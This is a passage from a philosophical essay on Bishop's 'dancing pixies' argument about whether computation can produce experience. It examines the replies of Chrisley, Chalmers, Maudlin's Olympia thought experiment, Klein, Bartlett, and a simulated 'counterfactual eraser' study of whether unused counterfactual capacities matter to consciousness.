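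Chrisley also argues that Bishop's reasoning proves too much, because it would stop computational states from explaining anything, even computational phenomena. When a calculator shows 68 after someone enters 23 plus 45, we explain this by saying that it adds, which implies that it would have shown 69 if the second number had been 46. A display that plays back a recording might show the same digits without adding. If states that a machine never enters can't explain anything, we can't appeal to this difference. That is a good reason to accept counterfactual properties in explanations. But Bishop could reply that only the currents flowing at that moment made the digits light up, and that a pain is more like the lit digits than like the ability to add.

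Chrisley suggests why seeing might be more like the ability. On one theory of perception, part of seeing something is expecting how it would look if you moved. He treats this expectation as a disposition to produce the computational state that would accompany the new sensation, so a robot that lost those states would lose part of its present experience. This would explain how states the robot never enters contribute to its experience, but it depends on a contested theory and seems to fit the look of a solid object better than a patch of red or a headache.

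### Four robots and an optimising compiler

In a 2009 reply to Chrisley, Bishop argued that performing a test with a known result cannot affect experience. The example uses four robots, A to D, each with a red card in front of its colour sensor. Each robot stores its sensor reading in a memory location, as 255 for red light or 0 for darkness. All four run the same code, which loads the number and executes one sequence of instructions if it is 0 and another if it is not.

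| Robot | Why the memory holds 255 | Would other light change the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The sensor works normally | Yes |
| B | A red light shines on the sensor permanently | Yes |
| C | The sensor is faulty and always registers 255 | No |
| D | The circuit always stores 255, whatever the sensor registers | No |

Bishop argues that if A sees red, so do the others, since the program does the same thing in each. Chalmers can agree, because C and D are like the robot with the damaged frame store. Their programs would still respond correctly to a 0.

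Bishop then uses optimising compilers to argue against Chrisley. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, and an optimising compiler also tries to make those instructions run faster. If the code tests whether 11 is greater than 10, the compiler may drop the test and have the program go straight to the "yes" branch. Bishop says it would do the same with robot D's test. If this changed what D felt, a robot's feelings would depend on which compiler its maker had used, and Bishop considers that absurd.

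No input could make 11 smaller than 10, so dropping that test takes away nothing the machine could have done. Robot D's program, however, could have handled a 0, and dropping its test removes that ability. An ordinary compiler would also keep Robot D's test unless somebody supplied the fixed value, because that value comes from the circuit and not from the code.

It is not absurd for experience to depend on the compiler, because optimising compilers preserve a program's output but can change how the program produces it. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. A good compiler would leave out the test because its result doesn't affect the output. Anyone who thinks that internal workings matter to the mind already has to accept that such a compiler could remove something important.

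### Keeping the tests

Bishop offered a better version the same year, using partial evaluation, a technique that fits a program to input known in advance. His argument begins with a real robot looking at a red square and an exact virtual copy of the robot looking at a virtual red square. Since the programmers know everything the virtual robot will see, they can recompile its program in two ways. The first compiler precomputes the values in the visual pathway and removes all unused code, including the tests. Bishop concedes that Chrisley and Chalmers can both object to the resulting robot, because it runs different instructions. The second compiler keeps every test and removes only the code that would have run if a test had come out the other way. The virtual robot then executes exactly the same instructions as before.

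This example isolates the issue much better than the 2002 deletions. The second compiler removes only what the robot never uses, so Chrisley can no longer point to a missing test. He can still say that the memory's contents differ physically. Bishop answers with the activity thesis, which holds that the same physical activity gives the same experience.

But the second compiler leaves a robot that still checks each condition, unlike a wind-up robot. It would probably crash if a check came out differently. A rock checks nothing, so Bishop would need a further step to get from this robot to the rock.

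Bishop concedes that the larger system, including the compiler, is still sensitive to counterfactuals, because the compiler would have kept different code if the programmers had chosen a blue square. This does little to help Chalmers, since the compiler finished its work before the run began. Bishop also concedes that the reductio strictly no longer holds against the real robot, whose input nobody can give to a compiler in advance. He thinks this doesn't help the computationalist, because the robot's feelings would then depend on its interactions with the real world and not on its program alone. This second concession seems unnecessary, because if an engineer disconnects a real robot's camera and stores a red square in its memory, as Bishop proposes elsewhere, the programmers know that robot's visual input in advance too.

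## Does experience depend only on what a system actually does?

Bishop argues that branches a robot never uses cannot affect what it feels. He relies on the activity thesis, which is that two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during that period. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, calls this the supervenience thesis. Without it, Bishop has only the intuition that code that never runs cannot matter, an intuition Chalmers does not share.

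Maudlin published a closely related argument in 1989. Bishop does not mention Maudlin in his 2002 rejoinder, but he does in the papers he published in 2009.

Maudlin's main reason for the thesis is that experiences happen at definite times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, or spend five minutes wondering about a theorem, and the natural explanation is that experience depends on what the brain is doing at that time. Stimulating particular areas of the brain also produces pains and visual experiences at that moment. These facts show that activity matters, but not that only activity matters, because a working brain always has its capacities too. The argument needs only the narrower claim that adding or removing an inert object with no causal influence on a system cannot change what the system feels.

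### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin argues against the view that running a certain program on a certain input produces, say, a toothache. He states the argument in terms of Turing machines, abstract computers that read and change symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a table. A computationalist must hold that any machine running the program on that tape has the toothache, and that nothing has it without performing some non-trivial computation. Maudlin argues that these two claims conflict with the activity thesis. To show this, he designs a machine that runs the program with as little physical activity as possible.

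Maudlin begins with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the program in the ordinary way. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each standing for one symbol when full and another when empty. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them on the toothache run. If Klara visits a trough twice, he adds another trough at the later place in the row and connects the two with a pipe, so that they count as one.

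Olympia is much simpler than Klara. An arm travels along the row of troughs from left to right, filling some with a hose and knocking a rod to drain others, and so makes the same changes to the tape that Klara would make. The arm would do the same things whatever the troughs already contained, so at this stage no computationalist would say that Olympia feels a toothache.

Maudlin then adds counterfactual sensitivity by attaching a copy of Klara to each trough. A wooden block holds each copy in the state Klara would be in at that step. Each trough also has a float, set at the water level expected on the toothache run, and a latch releases the float when the arm arrives. If the water is at a different level, the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and another chain stops the arm. Olympia now responds correctly to every possible tape, but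 on the toothache run the water is always at the expected level, so no float moves and every copy of Klara stays still.

Finally, Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy so that it doesn't touch them. If a wooden block came out, the gears would now jam on the metal.

| Machine | What moves on the toothache run | What would happen with a different tape | Does it run the program? |
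|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | The arm and the water | The arm would carry on regardless | No |
| Copies of Klara attached | The arm, the water and the latches | A copy of Klara would take over | Yes |
| Copies attached, metal in place | The arm, the water and the latches | A copy of Klara would start and jam | No |

The metal changes nothing that happens on the toothache run, yet the computationalist must say that Olympia has a toothache only without it. Maudlin also imagines the chains rusting slowly while Olympia repeats the run. Once they became too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache would have to stop, though nothing in the machine's operation had changed.

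Chrisley replied to Bishop that machines with different counterfactual properties also differ physically, but this does not remove the difficulty. Maudlin had already distinguished a system's physical make-up from its physical activity, using the example of a pinball table. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball still follows the same path for the same reasons, even though the table has changed and a ball launched differently might now take a different path.

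Maudlin applies the same reasoning to the brain. If a future recording device showed every neuron firing in exactly the same pattern during two periods, researchers would infer that the person had the same experience both times. A computationalist would first have to ask whether some unused connection had been cut in between. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a computationalist can reply that losing one connection out of trillions barely changes the brain's program. Olympia is harder to answer, because the metal disables all the copies of Klara at once.

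In a footnote to his 1996 paper on Putnam's rock, Chalmers says that Maudlin has raised "very interesting questions" about whether counterfactuals matter to experience, and that the argument needs in-depth treatment in its own right, which the paper does not provide. His later website reply to Bishop implies an answer, because a law connecting experience to dispositions would allow the metal to affect experience. This answer is consistent, but it means accepting the result that Maudlin finds incredible.

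Maudlin does not extend his argument to rocks, as Bishop does. He rules out the kind of labelling that would let a rock on a table change state merely because the time had passed from 12:00 to 12:01. He also rejects the Chinese Room argument, which Bishop accepts. Maudlin thinks running a program is not enough for experience, but the right pattern of causes might be. He leaves open whether a silicon brain, or even a brain of water pipes, could be conscious, because its parts would act on one another as neurons do, unlike Olympia's arm and the idle copies of Klara.

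### From a pruned machine to a rock

In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) tries to keep both computationalism and the activity thesis. The superfluous structure is idle machinery such as the copies of Klara. Maudlin's argument depends on the assumption that a machine must have such machinery to run a program, and Klein rejects that assumption.

Suppose a machine's table has eight entries and one run uses only five. On Klein's account, a machine with just those five entries still computes that run, because its standing dispositions drive it from each state to the next. The three missing entries matter only to other runs, so a machine can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all inputs. But Chalmers's definition requires all eight entries to hold as strong conditionals.

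A rock's transitions are unreliable, so it lacks the dispositions that drive even the five-entry machine. Klein can therefore agree with Bishop that deleting unused entries does not affect experience, and still deny that rocks feel anything.

Turing's wheel shows how different the two cases are. In the run with the brake on, on, off, off, off, the wheel uses four of the six entries in its transition table. It never uses the entries for Q2 and Q3 with the brake on, so an engineer could delete them and the pruned wheel would still go through the run correctly. The table compares this pruned wheel with the six-position wheel that Bishop labels to match the same run. Each line shows what would happen if the brake had the opposite setting at that tick alone.

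| Tick | Changed brake setting | Turing's wheel | Pruned wheel | Six-position wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | Q1 to Q2 | Q1 to Q2 | Q1 to Q1 |
| 2 | off | Q1 to Q2 | Q1 to Q2 | Q1 to Q1 |
| 3 | on | Q1 to Q1 | Q1 to Q1 | Q1 to Q2 |
| 4 | on | Q2 to Q2 | no entry | Q2 to Q3 |
| 5 | on | Q3 to Q3 | no entry | Q3 to Q1 |

The pruned wheel still has a working brake, and the brake's position is part of the reason the wheel stays in Q1 for two ticks and then leaves. The brake plays no part in explaining what the six-position wheel does.

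Bishop's deletions turn a full machine into a pruned one. To extend the argument to a rock, he also needs the premise that what drives a system from one state to the next makes no difference to experience, as long as the states come in the right order. The activity thesis does not supply this premise, because it applies only to systems with exactly the same physical activity, and nothing that happens in a rock resembles the currents in a robot's circuits. Bishop could add that the material does not matter, but a computationalist accepts this only for systems that run the program. "The same activity" means the same physical events when Bishop compares two robots, but it can mean only the same series of labels when he compares a robot with a rock. A computationalist can accept the activity thesis in the first sense and reject it in the second.

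Klein's answer is less decisive against Bishop's milometer. A milometer driven by a steady motor moves reliably from each number to the next, so its changes do come from standing dispositions. If a robot's run were only a chain of single states, the milometer would have a disposition for every step. To rule out the milometer, Klein probably needs something like Chalmers's requirement that a system's state have separate parts that affect one another.

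### Bartlett's dilemma

In *Computational theories of conscious experience*, the philosopher Gary Bartlett (2012) argues that Klein cannot hold both computationalism and the activity thesis. If only physical activity matters to experience, then a rock whose activity matches the pruned machine's must have the same experience, regardless of what causes the rock's activity. If the machine's dispositions matter too, then two systems with the same activity could have different experiences, which contradicts the activity thesis. Bartlett is unsure how to interpret Klein on this point, but thinks the account fails either way.

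An ordinary rock does not mimic a machine's physical activity, so Bartlett's first alternative is more convincing with a closer imitation. Maudlin discusses one, from a 1981 story by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Someone cuts the connections between a brain's neurons and gives each neuron a cartridge that stimulates it exactly when its neighbours would have. Every neuron fires as before, but none makes another fire. If activity means only which neurons fire and when, the activity thesis implies that the experience continues, even if someone scatters the neurons across the universe.

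Klein could avoid this result by counting causes as part of the activity. A neuron that fires because its neighbour fired would then be doing something different from one that fires because of a cartridge. On this view, only the dispositions that drive a run matter. Olympia would lack the toothache whether or not the copies of Klara work, because the arm moves along the troughs in the same way in either case. This gives up the strictest form of the activity thesis but keeps the narrower claim about inert objects, which is all that Maudlin's argument needs. It also implies, contrary to Chalmers's definition, that a machine can respond correctly to every possible tape, as Olympia does, and still not compute in the sense that matters to experience.

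Bartlett supports the activity thesis with evidence from the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere of a patient's brain. The patient can remain conscious while that hemisphere is inactive. Bartlett admits that this evidence is not conclusive. One reason is that the drug both stops the hemisphere's activity and prevents its neurons from responding normally to signals, so the test cannot show which change matters to experience. A decisive test would have to remove a brain's unused capacities without changing its activity.

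### Replaying a brain's activity

Gidon, Aru and Larkum, in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), describe how such a test might work and simulate it on a computer. Their artificial brain has five neurons and two input nodes. Green light activates both nodes and makes all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activates one node and makes one neuron fire. They recorded the voltage in every neuron during green light, then replayed the recording into the same neurons.

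Gidon and colleagues considered two methods of replay. One overwrites each neuron's voltage and ignores the signals from other neurons, much like Zuboff's cartridges. The other imitates a voltage clamp, a laboratory device that measures a neuron's voltage and injects current only when the voltage departs from a set value. When they showed the system red light with the clamp set to the green recording, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the voltages already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current and the neurons drove one another as they would have without it.

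With the clamp on, the network could not have responded differently to red light, so it loses its counterfactual sensitivity. During green light, however, the clamp does nothing to the neurons. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that a computationalist must accept that switching on a device that does nothing to a brain can alter or abolish its experience.

The five neurons only stand in for a conscious brain, so the simulation is not evidence about what anything feels. But it avoids one weakness of Olympia, whose arm is so unlike a brain that a computationalist can deny it feels anything on any run. With the idle clamp, everything that normally happens in the brain still happens, including the causal interactions between neurons. If only the dispositions that drive a run matter, the experience should continue with the idle clamp but not when the replay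 overwrites the neurons. A computationalist who requires full counterfactual sensitivity has to treat both replays the same way.

A computationalist could reply that the clamped neurons keep their own dispositions, and that the clamp only prevents them from having their usual effects. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it would not break if someone dropped the box. If the program belongs to the neurons alone, it is still intact. Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the computing system, because with the clamp on, the system can no longer reach the states it would have reached under red light. A computationalist could reasonably draw the boundary around the brain instead. This reply would not help with Olympia's rusted chains, which have lost the strength to pull out the blocks.

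The activity thesis also has opponents outside computationalism. Integrated information theory, a prominent scientific theory of consciousness, holds that experience depends on the states and transitions a system is capable of. As Gidon and colleagues explain, the theory implies that a brain whose neurons were all silent could still be highly conscious, as long as the neurons could still affect one another. Supporters of the theory therefore accept that the idle clamp would reduce consciousness. Many people would count this against the theory, but Bishop still cannot assume that everyone accepts the activity thesis.

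Recent writers on AI consciousness still treat the problem as open. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to conscious AI, includes the objection that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness seems not to. It keeps this objection even granting that a videotape of someone's life computes nothing.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a system is conscious only if its physical mechanism itself realises the structure that a theory identifies with consciousness. This condition is meant to exclude both replayed traces, which have too few counterfactuals, and Olympia, whose counterfactuals depend on inactive parts. Even a look-up table that gave all the right answers would qualify only if it physically realised the same structure. The condition is close to Maudlin's suggestion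 that the activity of a conscious system must directly support its counterfactuals. Its results are plausible, but a defender still has to explain why counterfactuals should matter to experience when active parts support them but not when inactive parts do.

### Bishop's later restatements

Bishop restated the pixies argument in 2021, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, and again with Slawomir Nasuto in November 2026. The 2026 version does not discuss the objection from counterfactuals or cite Chalmers, Maudlin or Klein. It is also easier to attack, because Bishop and Nasuto write that arbitrary physical systems can implement arbitrary computations over a finite time under a suitable interpretation. This is closer to Putnam's original claim, which Chalmers had answered, than to Bishop's more careful claim about a single execution trace.

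Bishop and Nasuto do answer a newer opponent, the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who argues that causal organisation needs no observer, since voltages in a circuit affect other voltages whether or not anyone labels them. They accept this, but reply that "the right organisation" is still an abstract type, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. This reply is weak because the same is true of the self-maintaining metabolism on which they think consciousness depends. People choose the category "metabolism", but whether a cell has one does not depend on them.

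Their other reply is that two systems could share a causal organisation while only one of them was alive and had a stake in its own survival. If experience requires metabolism, neither a robot nor a rock has experiences, and the number of unused branches in a program is irrelevant. But this is a separate theory of consciousness, and it needs evidence that the pixies argument does not provide.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Bishop by name in 2025 or 2026. Gidon and colleagues cite the 2002 rejoinder once, in a list of earlier works on counterfactuals, but do not discuss its argument.
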